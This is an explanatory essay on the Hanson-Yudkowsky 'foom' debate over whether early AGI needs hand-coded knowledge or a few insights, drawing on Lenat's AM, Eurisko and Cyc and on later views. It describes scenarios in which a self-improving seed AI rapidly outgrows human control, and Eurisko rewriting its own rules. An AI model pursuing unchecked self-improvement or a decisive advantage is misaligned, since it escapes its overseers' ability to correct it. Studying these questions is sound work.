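# Hand-coded knowledge or learned capability: how much must programmers write to build an early AGI?

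## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Such a system would have to know an enormous amount, much of it too ordinary for anyone to look up, such as that employers pay wages, that wet floors are slippery, and that a dropped glass may break. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of this knowledge programmers would have to write and how much the machine could learn.

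A programmer could write a rule into the machine that a glass object may break if it falls onto a hard surface. For the rule to be useful, someone must also write that wine glasses are glass objects, that tiles are hard and carpets are not, and that things fall when people let go of them. A store of such statements in a formal language is called a knowledge base, and each statement is an assertion. A separate program, the inference engine, combines assertions to draw conclusions. The machine could instead learn from text. Novels and insurance claims contain many sentences about people dropping glasses and sweeping up the pieces, and a program that learns to predict text can learn from them that dropped glasses may break, without a programmer stating it. Alternatively, a robot could knock glasses off a table and record what happens.

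People do different work in each case. The rule is hand-coded knowledge, which people write for the machine to use as it stands. The novels are human-made data, which people wrote for one another, so the machine has to extract what it needs. The robot discovers the fact itself, but programmers still had to write the software that lets it learn from a broken glass. Testing whether the machine knows about glass would not show which of these had happened, yet an estimate of how much programmers must write depends almost entirely on the difference.

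### The people and their terms

The fullest record of the disagreement is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They refer throughout to the work of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who took no part in the exchange. Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. When it stopped making progress, he concluded that it had known too little, and he then started Cyc, a vast knowledge base that people fill by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion persuasive, but Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how intelligence works would be most of what programmers needed to build an AGI.

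Hanson described the difference as one between an inclination toward architecture and an inclination toward content. Content is what a system knows, whether someone typed it in or the system took it from data or discovered it. Architecture is the general design by which a system learns, stores and uses content. The fact about glass is content, and the inference engine or learning algorithm is architecture. The border between the two is not sharp. Hanson said in the live debate that he would call most of what makes a mind powerful "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", since a million little pieces of design hardly deserve the grander word. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether architecture or content made it work. One can at least try to find out how much of a program people had to write by examining it.

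A seed AI is a first program, weaker than its successors, that can improve its own design. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe how one might originate. He pictured a small team adding some new insights to the published ones and writing an AI that could reprogram itself, which would then make the remaining improvements. He expected this to lead to foom, a fast rise of one AI system far beyond all others through self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes a passage in which he says he means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, with a resulting system that could soon deliver technology people would need decades to develop.

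A seed AI need not start out knowing anything about glasses, but it must be good enough at learning, and at improving itself, to find out about them. The amount of hand-coded knowledge it needs matters for foom because a small team is unlikely to build a seed AI if even the smallest workable one requires tens of millions of assertions.

The debate began on 12 November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, with a post in which Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Weeks of posts followed, including Hanson's "I Heart Cyc" and guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI published the posts as a book in 2013, with a transcript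 of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. LessWrong also lists a further post by Hanson from 2014. The argument resumed in October 2017, after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go in three days of play against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed it as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that it was very little evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could do well without much content.

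### Three claims that can come apart

"Knowledge is the bottleneck" can mean that an AGI must know a great deal, that people must write this knowledge for the machine, or that the knowledge accumulates across many firms and laboratories rather than inside one project. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

There is little dispute that an AGI must know a lot. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the new AI absorbs large amounts of information from the Internet. But he doubts the value of the knowledge people have accumulated. In 2017 he stressed that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go tactics and played better as a result. Hanson puts far more weight on human knowledge. In 2011 he said that machines were "way, way behind us" and that a machine that had to rediscover the whole world alone would stay behind unless it could somehow inherit what people have.

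Hanson thinks that knowledge matters enormously, but not that programmers must always write it. In 2008 he endorsed Lenat's plan to write knowledge by hand until there was enough to build systems that could ask questions, read and learn for themselves. Writing by hand was only the first stage of this plan, so the disagreement was about how long that stage must last. Hanson also thought that the most likely way to get human knowledge into computers was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a detailed model of it. All the content of an emulation comes from the person scanned, without programmers typing in any of it.

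The distinction also explains how people can cite the same system as evidence for opposite sides. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats language models' heavy use of human text as some evidence for Hanson's view that content matters a lot. A commenter below the review objects that Hanson had been defending Cyc, and with it the idea that each skill needs its own custom engineering. The two may not disagree, since the reviewer is judging whether a machine needs human knowledge and the commenter is judging whether people must build it in.

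Whether progress will be spread across many firms is another separate question, and in 2011 Hanson said it was the real one. He accepted that the world economy might grow much faster once machines did most of the thinking, but he doubted that one small team could outgrow everyone else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on a related debate, likens Hanson's view to the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention gives other people something to build on. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no great leap was possible and claiming that the leap would happen in many places at once. The complaint had some merit, because when Hanson was asked whether a much better architecture could exist, he tended to answer that other people would have computers in their basements too.

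The amount of hand-coding does not settle whether one project would get far ahead of the others. One organisation built Cyc by hand, and Yudkowsky said that it "was supposed to go foom" once it held enough knowledge. Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much would be enough. Most leading systems that learn now share a single design, the transformer, and according to the review, an improvement to it would help people working on language, speech and images. Many companies could therefore have a small program that learns nearly everything.

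### What forecasts depend on the answer

Cost is the easiest to work out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI needed 100 million assertions and that a trained person took five minutes to write each one. That would take a little over 8 million hours, or about 4,000 working years, so a company with 400 trained people would finish in roughly a decade. The company could estimate the bill in advance and finish sooner by hiring more people. If the machine learns its facts instead, programmers may write about the same amount whether it ends up with a million facts or a billion, and the money goes on computers and data.

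A short program may still need a lot of computing power, so someone could be right about how little people must write and badly wrong about the hardware. Yudkowsky once roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. The review counts his low opinion of the importance of computing power among his clearest mistakes, since progress over the following decade relied on increasing amounts of it.

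The arrival date depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He gave an example in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in which AGI is on average two centuries away. If it arrives in one jump that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% over the next ten years. If it arrives through many small gains, the date might shift by 10% either way, to between 180 and 220 years from now, so the chance for the next decade is close to zero. Hanson did think AI was at least a century away, but he said so before GPT-3 and the much stronger language models that followed. The argument also works with a nearer date. If AGI is on average twenty years away, the chance that it arrives next year is 5% with a single jump and still almost zero with small gains.

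Hand-coding knowledge can lead to a sudden jump in capability, even though a knowledge base grows one assertion at a time. Lenat's plan included a point at which the system would know enough to read for itself, and its growth would then no longer be limited by how fast people could type. An observer who tracked only the number of assertions might not see this coming. Hanson accepted a similar threshold for brain emulation, where a model that is almost right does nothing useful and a slightly better one suddenly works as well as a person.

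How quickly a system improves after that depends on where its content comes from. A program can take in existing text as fast as its hardware allows, until the text runs out. A computer can gain experience quickly in Go because it can play both sides, but a robot that must wait for each glass to fall learns slowly. Yudkowsky granted in 2017 that Go is a closed system. He suggested that his opponents might now fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker could not learn quickly, and he thought it reckless to stake much on that claim.

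The dispute is also about how large a team is needed to build AGI. Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose group set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. The group had the key ideas years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools also require "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. If AGI is similar, a small team can contribute to it but can't build it alone. Yudkowsky's institute planned on the opposite assumption. According to the review, in 2006 the institute was asking for money on its website to create a self-improving AI itself.

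When to start preparing depends on both team size and lumpiness. Hanson said in 2019 that in the foom scenario, people can influence the outcome only before the event, and since nobody can say when that is, they have to start early. He himself thinks it is better to wait until there are concrete designs to examine. But he never put the chance of foom at zero, and he told the audience at Jane Street that somebody should be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

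## Why did Lenat and Hanson expect knowledge to be written by hand?

Before Lenat turned to entering facts by hand, he tried to have a program discover knowledge itself. His first well-known program, AM, began with a small stock of ideas about sets and had to find the rest of its mathematics alone. It did surprisingly well for a while and then stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat spent the next several years trying to fix this, and his eventual explanation of why AM stalled became the basis for Cyc and for much of Hanson's side of the debate.

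### How AM worked

In *AM*, Lenat (1976) set out to model the part of mathematical research where someone decides which new concepts and conjectures are worth pursuing. The program did not prove anything. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples, more general versions and a number for its worth. Lenat left most of the slots blank.

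He also wrote roughly 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, in if-then form. One concerns predicates, which are tests that an object either passes or fails. Under this heuristic, if ten times as many objects fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting.

AM kept an agenda of tasks it could do next, such as "find examples of set equality". Each task had reasons for doing it and a priority that AM calculated from those reasons. AM took the highest-priority task, ran the heuristics relevant to it, and went back to the agenda for the next one. A heuristic could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda. If a heuristic proposed an existing task for a new reason, the task could move up the agenda.

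AM got from sets to prime numbers in this way. It looked for pairs of equal sets, found very few, and so tried weaker versions of equality. One of these was "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers. Addition came from the union of sets. AM reached multiplication by four separate routes, and so gave it a high worth. Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication is splitting a number into factors. A further heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest factors are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but AM had started without the concept of a number.

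AM found nothing interesting about exponentiation and never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, so it got no further in number theory. Its performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this to AM's trouble creating good heuristics for its new concepts. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, he called heuristics "compiled hindsight", and there is no hindsight yet about a concept AM has just created.

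AM's design made this shortage worse. AM considered only what its heuristics proposed, so deleting one left it with less to do. In a chess program, by contrast, the rules determine the legal moves and the heuristics narrow them down, so deleting a heuristic leaves more moves to search. On a rough count, each of AM's discoveries depended on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so there would be about as many discoveries as heuristics. Lenat could get AM going again by writing more heuristics, but the effect never lasted.

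### Eurisko

If AM stopped because it ran out of heuristics, the obvious solution was a program that could discover new ones. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to do this. It treated each heuristic as a concept with its own slots, so one heuristic could alter or combine others just as AM had altered mathematical definitions. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the new heuristics were at first almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

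Lenat traced the problem to the way he had written the heuristics down. AM stored the definition of each concept as code in the programming language Lisp, and simple mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp. The definition of "a set of sets" takes two or three lines, and replacing "set" with "list" in those lines produces another sensible concept. Lenat realised that AM had been searching through short Lisp programs, a large share of which meant something in mathematics, and he wrote that this made its success look "much more like a fluke". As AM's definitions grew to half a page, changes to them made sense less often.

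Heuristics had this problem from the beginning, because many of them contained more than a page of Lisp. Lenat split them into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce usable heuristics, though not many. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory.

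Eurisko did much better at Traveller, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played it by hand, but he had to describe it to Eurisko in 146 hand-written concepts. Each was about half a page long, which made some 70 pages for a game with over 100 pages of rules. Eurisko then altered a fleet, simulated a battle between the new design and an old one, and framed general rules that would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules in more battles and used the ones that held up to guide later designs.

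After 1,300 hours of this, Eurisko had replaced the usual fleet of about 20 large ships with one of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Eurisko won the American national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat had checked the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

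Eurisko was also an early test of the idea behind a seed AI, since it could modify its own rules. Lenat had stored its control code, the part that decides what to work on next, in a form that Eurisko could edit, but the edits always caused bugs. At one point, Eurisko acquired the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and this heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

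### Which part of AM did the work?

Lenat credited AM's success to its heuristics, but other researchers could not easily check this because he had not published the code they needed. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI: people built large, impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. They argued that AM's control structure was probably more complicated than the simple loop in Lenat's thesis. Many of the heuristics were also too vague for anyone else to program. One, for instance, classes a certain kind of conjecture as interesting without specifying how interesting. If the control code did more than Lenat had described, AM was weaker evidence that a program's power comes from the knowledge people put into it.

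In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown replied that most of the complaints came from misreading, or from detail lost when a large piece of code becomes a short English phrase. They admitted that the thesis had some real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code.

AM's heuristics relied on Lisp functions, some of which tested whether two concepts were similar or whether something happened "not often". Lenat had thought these functions were trivial, but he and Brown later recognised that they contained a lot of knowledge about elementary mathematics, because such crude tests were adequate only in a field with the right structure. The count of 115 concepts and 250 heuristics therefore leaves out some of the hand-written part of AM.

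Counting heuristics can also overstate the size of the hand-written part. Lenat and two colleagues condensed most of AM's heuristics into 50 for Eurisko. When Lenat gave Eurisko the same starting concepts as AM, it still repeated many of AM's results.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. He thought Lenat's efforts to explain its problems were unusual, though, in a field that tended to drop projects after a few good examples. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that could explain its successes and failures. This criticism is mostly fair, because although Lenat experimented with AM for his thesis by adding and removing concepts and changing heuristics, he did not separate the possible reasons for AM's decline.

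### From Eurisko to Cyc

Lenat concluded that his programs had stopped making discoveries because they had too little knowledge. A stuck mathematician can take an idea from physics or a card game, but AM, one of those programs, had only the few concepts already in it to draw on. In 1983 Lenat was already listing breadth of vision and sources of metaphor and analogy among people's advantages over machines. A program with enough general knowledge might find new heuristics where AM could not.

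He applied the same reasoning to learning in general, which he thought happens at the edge of what the learner already knows. Take the sentence "Anna dropped her glass and went to find a broom". A reader who knows that glasses break, that broken glass is dangerous and that people sweep it up with brooms can work out what happened, and may also learn something about Anna. A program that knows none of this can't tell that the glass broke, because the writer left that out. Writers seldom state what every reader knows, so a program could not pick up this basic knowledge by reading and would need to have it before it started.

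Lenat therefore thought that people had to write the first part by hand, and he launched Cyc in 1984 to do so. He expected Cyc to start reading ordinary text and running its own experiments once it had enough knowledge. He thought the early work would be slow, but that each new assertion would make the next one easier to learn. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quotes, Ramanathan Guha and Lenat wrote that "someone has to bite the Content bullet". They changed Cyc's code only when they found knowledge it could not handle.

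The argument depends on the idea that a program must understand a sentence before it can learn from it. A program that learns by predicting text can learn from a sentence without understanding it first. It can start by learning which words tend to occur together and get the rest from millions of other sentences, some of which mention broken glass. Lenat's argument applies best to programs like his own, which had to turn each sentence into formal assertions before they could use it.

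### Hanson's case

Hanson wrote "I Heart Cyc" in reply to Yudkowsky, who had said that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko this much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. The lesson, as Hanson put it, was that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch when they should have joined together to build larger knowledge bases.

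This argument relies on Lenat's testimony, which is some evidence because he had watched both programs run for years. Hanson also had evidence from the history of innovation, such as the failure of Engelbart's team to pull ahead of its rivals. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because it would have given him the remaining big ideas but not the many small ones.

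Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what this example meant for AI. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not helped people enough in making even better tools, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would become much better at making further improvements. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

Hanson also thought that complex software was mostly detail. Someone could sketch the general design of an airline booking system on a whiteboard, but most of the code handles refunds, missed connections and babies without their own seats. In another post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", he compared minds to cities. Both have a huge number of interdependent parts, and nobody knows enough to redesign the whole thing at once, so he expected both to improve gradually. If minds are like this, a team with a brilliant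 new architecture would still have most of its work left to do.

The history of innovation supports Hanson's claim that powerful systems need a great deal of accumulated content, but that content could come from a learning program rather than from programmers. Engelbart's successors had to find their small improvements themselves because their tools could not. But once Lenat had described the game to Eurisko, it found many of the small facts about fleet design without him.

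Hanson defended hand-coding in 2008. He argued that since nobody knew how to build a machine that learns like a baby, researchers had to collect what knowledge they could without knowing exactly which parts would be useful. He also expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc's assertions are more structured. Language models have since learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc first. Hanson was not committed to Cyc's design, and said that other architectures might well work better. He also didn't think Cyc was close to success, since it seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense.

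In 2011 he conceded that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough, which points to a serious weakness in a plan that depends on crossing a threshold. If a knowledge base doesn't start learning for itself, its builders can always say it needs to be bigger, and an outsider can't tell whether they are nearly there or on the wrong track.

### Did AM need more facts?

Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant the kind of abstract knowledge that "lets humans fly through the search space". So he too thought Eurisko was missing knowledge, but not the kind that people were typing into Cyc. He pointed out that a trainer could teach chimpanzees to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but could not explain to them that Paris is the capital of France. He added that chimpanzees have a far more sophisticated cognitive architecture than Cyc.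 Hanson replied that computers can already do many things that chimpanzees cannot, so answering encyclopedia questions might be as good a place to start as any.

AM's results give Lenat's view some support. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive with them as it had been with sets, so new content could give the same program more to discover. Eurisko's results also support the emphasis on content. Lenat found that very general methods, such as making small changes and keeping whatever works best, hardly ever produced anything useful, and that writing a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient.

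But Lenat's 1983 explanation of AM's decline had little to do with a shortage of facts. He listed four things that could have helped: new operations for changing concepts, new heuristics, a new way of representing concepts that would make their definitions short again, and better cooperation with a human expert. He thought the last two were the most powerful. Eurisko began producing useful heuristics after he changed how it stored them, which is a change of architecture rather than content. Lenat made most of that change himself, after several years of poor results, while Eurisko only occasionally found a useful new kind of slot. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that the program lacked insight, although that idea doesn't explain how to build insight into a program.

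The kind of knowledge AM lacked is also a problem for Lenat's conclusion. AM needed to know more about mathematics, and it is hard to see how knowing that employers pay wages would have helped it get further with exponentiation. Common sense could help indirectly, by supplying analogies, but neither AM nor Eurisko had enough of it to test this. In Traveller, lacking common sense was even an advantage. Lenat thought that most human players had designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, whereas Eurisko had few preconceptions and found loopholes in the rules.

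Lenat could have tested his conclusion by giving Eurisko a large amount of knowledge from unrelated fields, leaving its search methods and representation unchanged, and seeing whether it discovered more in mathematics. If it did, a lack of general knowledge was probably part of the problem. If the added knowledge made no difference until someone changed the representation, Yudkowsky would have the better explanation. Without such an experiment, AM's decline is compatible with both explanations.

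Even if AM stopped for lack of knowledge, that doesn't show that people have to write a program's knowledge by hand. AM could not read books or collect data from the world, so it could get new knowledge only from its own search or from Lenat. Once the search stopped producing anything, Lenat had to write more himself, but a program that could learn from text would have had another source.

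## Why did Yudkowsky expect a few insights to be enough?

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build a complete but very weak mind rather than type in facts about the world. They would keep improving this mind until it could take over the work itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) assumed that such a seed AI would keep enhancing itself until it could decide what to do next.

A very weak mind might sound like a short program, but Yudkowsky's early papers called for a large and complicated one.

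### What programmers would write

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described intelligence as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. He thought that a mind without one of its essential parts would fail completely, like a body without a heart, rather than just work less efficiently. He described the system at five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

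Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as logic or parallel processing would explain all of intelligence. He did not believe that one algorithm could capture the essence of intelligence. He thought the first AI could be primitive compared with a person and still need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity".

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set two early goals. The parts would first have to work in isolation, then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, for which the programmers had planned every step and set up all the machinery in advance. They would therefore have to write a lot before the system had a thought of its own, although most of it would be architecture rather than facts about glasses or wages.

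In a February 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building an AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", or safe for people.

He also suggested giving the AI a sense for perceiving the structure of code. People have a visual cortex that picks out objects effortlessly but nothing similar for programs, so he compared human programmers to blind painters. An AI with this sense might become better than people at programming while still being worse at other things.

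Yudkowsky expected the AI to take over from the programmers gradually. In one of the 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he called a new AI a baby that would stop improving almost immediately if left to improve itself. An optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into faster machine code, has this problem. It can rewrite itself once and perhaps run 50% faster, but the faster version makes only the same optimisations, so the gains stop there. Programmers would have to keep improving the AI until each improvement it made to itself led to others.

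Suppose the programmers ask the AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses the old method for its own memory. It can switch to the new method and start its next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the interest grows steadily (y = mt) to a total of $200 after 20 years. If the owner reinvests it at the same rate, growth depends on the total so far (dy/dt = my), and the interest comes to about $573. He did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI, but he expected the feedback either to die out or to lead to foom, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

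Yudkowsky's examples of self-improving software, including Eurisko, had all stopped improving. He admitted in 2002 that nobody knew how capable an AI had to be before it could keep improving without people. The plan for Cyc had the same weakness.

### How many insights are missing?

Yudkowsky's example of an insight was calculus, which made a wide range of physics problems much easier. In the 2011 debate he used a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as his measure of one insight, because he considered it an insight into the nature of causality. He estimated how many more of that size people would need from what an encyclopedia of cognitive science suggests they do and don't understand. His answer was "about ten more insights. Definitely not one" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 445). He ruled out a thousand and thought a hundred unlikely.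 He admitted that the estimate was more of an intuition than something he could easily quantify.

Five pages later he says "one or two", but that is his estimate for getting ahead of everyone else, while ten was his estimate for understanding intelligence well enough to build it. Hanson had argued that an AI in a basement could overtake the rest of the world only if many powerful architectural improvements were waiting to be found, and Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky imagined one team having five insights of its own and taking "the other ten insights or whatever" from published work, so he was not attached to an exact number.

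A program based on ten insights could still be very large. The idea that a program can learn by adjusting itself to reduce its errors takes a minute to explain, but building one that learns well may take years. So the estimate is compatible with the complicated system in the 2002 paper.

But his impression of the brain seems to have changed. In 2002 he mentioned the 52 distinct areas on each side of the cerebral cortex just before saying that intelligence comes from a complex set of principles. In 2011 he mentioned the same 52 areas, along with the small number of human genes, and said that the brain "doesn't really look all that complicated". If the same fact can support either impression, it doesn't help much in estimating how many insights are needed.

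Yudkowsky's better argument to Hanson was that even if a mind needs a huge amount of content, there could be a master trick for producing it. He suggested learning, or Bayesian updating, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Science was another example, since chemists and biologists use the same experimental method to find different facts. So someone could accept everything Hanson says about the importance of content and still expect programmers to write only the trick. But Yudkowsky conceded that full Bayesian updating takes too much computation, so an AI would have to approximate it. The approximations could be short and general, or contain many of the small details that Hanson expected.

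### What is left when the names are gone?

Yudkowsky also thought that typing in assertions would not work, however many people typed. He called the contents of systems like Cyc "fake knowledge" and compared them to a tape recording of human words. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, since its search does not depend on what programmers call the queen. He thought Cyc might still understand the number four and check some simple mathematics, but would know nothing about the real world.

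The test is easy to try on three assertions about glass:

| Original assertion | With symbols for names | Another possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A wine glass is a glass object. | A G1 is a G2. | A moth is an insect. |
| A glass object that falls onto a hard surface may break. | A G2 that G3 a G4 may G5. | An insect that flies into a spider's web may die. |
| A tiled floor is a hard surface. | A G6 is a G4. | A cobweb is a spider's web. |

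An inference engine can conclude from the original assertions that a wine glass that falls onto a tiled floor may break. It concludes from the second column that a G1 that G3 a G6 may G5. The steps are the same because the engine only matches symbols. But the renamed assertions fit moths as well as glasses, because the connection to real glasses came from the English-speaking reader.

Hanson replied that people would fail too, since no one could converse if every word they spoke or heard became a new random symbol. This is a fair objection to judging a program only by its conversation. But unlike Cyc, which had no contact with the world except through symbols, a person could still pick up a glass, see that it was cracked, and learn the new word for "glass" when someone pointed to one.

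A commenter on "I Heart Cyc" took a better reply from cryptography. A very short coded message can have many sensible decodings, but as the message gets longer, fewer of them make sense, until only one remains. Cryptographers call the length at which this happens the unicity distance. The commenter thought the same could happen with assertions. Without its names, "the cat is on the mat" could just as well mean that the dog is under the sofa. But a large knowledge base might also contain the shape of a cat's pupils, and the facts that pupils are part of the eye and that eyes respond to light, which together would rule out dogs. In the glass example, adding that people drink from G1s would rule out moths, as long as other assertions fixed the meaning of "people" and "drink".

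A symbol that appears only once or twice remains ambiguous, so a large knowledge base can still leave many meanings open. The commenter also warned that finding the one correct reading might take enormous computing power, even for someone with perfect knowledge of the world. A program that has only the assertions has no knowledge of the world to compare them with. The reply therefore makes it plausible that Cyc contained real information about the world, but not that Cyc could use it.

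Another commenter, Marcello, argued that a string of symbols is knowledge only in relation to a system that can do something with it. A dollar bill stops being money on an island where nobody has ever seen one. A book of Go problems was knowledge for Marcello because he could do the exercises and play better. He said that people had written hundreds of books that could help a keen reader become a strong amateur, but nobody had yet written a program that played at that level, even though programmers could read the same books. He concluded that the information was easy to get but hard to process.

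Programs have since become far better than people at Go, but this supports Marcello's point if they improved because they processed information differently. Hanson still thought that Cyc would be easier for a machine to use than ordinary writing, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. A commenter objected that no large independent project ever seemed to have done so, and another replied that none had got far enough to need it. If the second commenter was right, these projects lacked a system that could use the knowledge, and more assertions would not have helped them.

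### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in architecture can matter enormously was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their DNA and have almost the same brain areas, although some are larger in people. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have added much complicated new machinery, since such machinery has to evolve piece by piece.

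Yet chimpanzees do no science. They know some things that most people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but this knowledge gives them no advantage in any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small addition to the architecture had let people work out in hours what evolution had needed millions of years to build up.

Hanson agreed that something important had happened to humans, but thought the gain came mostly from culture. Once people had language, they could pass on what they learned, and each generation started with more than the last. He suspected that chimpanzees lacked social skills more than intelligence, and said that tame ones could do many jobs, even in laboratories. Yudkowsky asked whether they would make good scientists. He brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills by watching researchers try to teach his mother but never became a scientist.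 Kanzi's case suggests that contact with human culture is not enough, though one ape is not much evidence.

Hanson also expected that if a group of people with better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would easily outcompete them, because it has accumulated so much more. And even if one change in architecture had made culture possible, he asked, how many more like it were there?

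The two explanations are compatible, since a change in the brain could have made culture possible, and culture could then have supplied most of the power. Hanson's explanation is a good reason to doubt that one isolated machine could quickly overtake everyone else. But it gives Lenat little support, because children learn culture from other people without anyone writing it into their brains. Yudkowsky expected an AI to take much of the same culture from the Internet.

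A bigger problem with using the comparison to estimate how much programmers must write is that programmers don't have an ape's brain to start from. The change that produced humans may have been small, but evolution made it to a brain that had taken hundreds of millions of years to develop. Yudkowsky made much the same observation in 2002, when he wrote that general intelligence appeared only after evolution had accumulated all the necessary subsystems. He thought programmers could instead build a primitive general intelligence first and use it to help build the rest. They might be able to, but the chimpanzee comparison is not evidence that they can.

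### A simple core in the cortex?

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, defended a new version of the argument. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that a small group could suddenly build superhuman AI once someone discovers it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think this depends on the AI improving itself, because programmers who understood the core would already have most of what they needed to build it.

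Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm that starts in a random state. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. People have used this design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution could not have prepared them for any of these. They can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without anyone having to re-engineer their brains first. There are dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

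This is close to the kind of theory Yudkowsky rejected in 2002. Byrnes says the cortex works with other parts of the brain, but he gives one learning algorithm most of the credit. His forecasts are correspondingly bold. He expects the new approach to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years, and guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superhuman AI will take no more than about 30 person-years of research. He thinks training could run on something like a single gaming graphics card.

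One objection is that someone should have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answers that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that a good idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but there may still be none to find here.

Some people who replied to Byrnes doubted that the brain is simple. One found it incoherent to cite the brain as evidence for a core simpler than language models, because the brain is messier than they are. This objection is only partly convincing, because a messy organ can carry out a simple algorithm, just as a computer with billions of transistors can add two numbers. But nobody can tell how much of the mess is necessary until someone knows what the cortex does.

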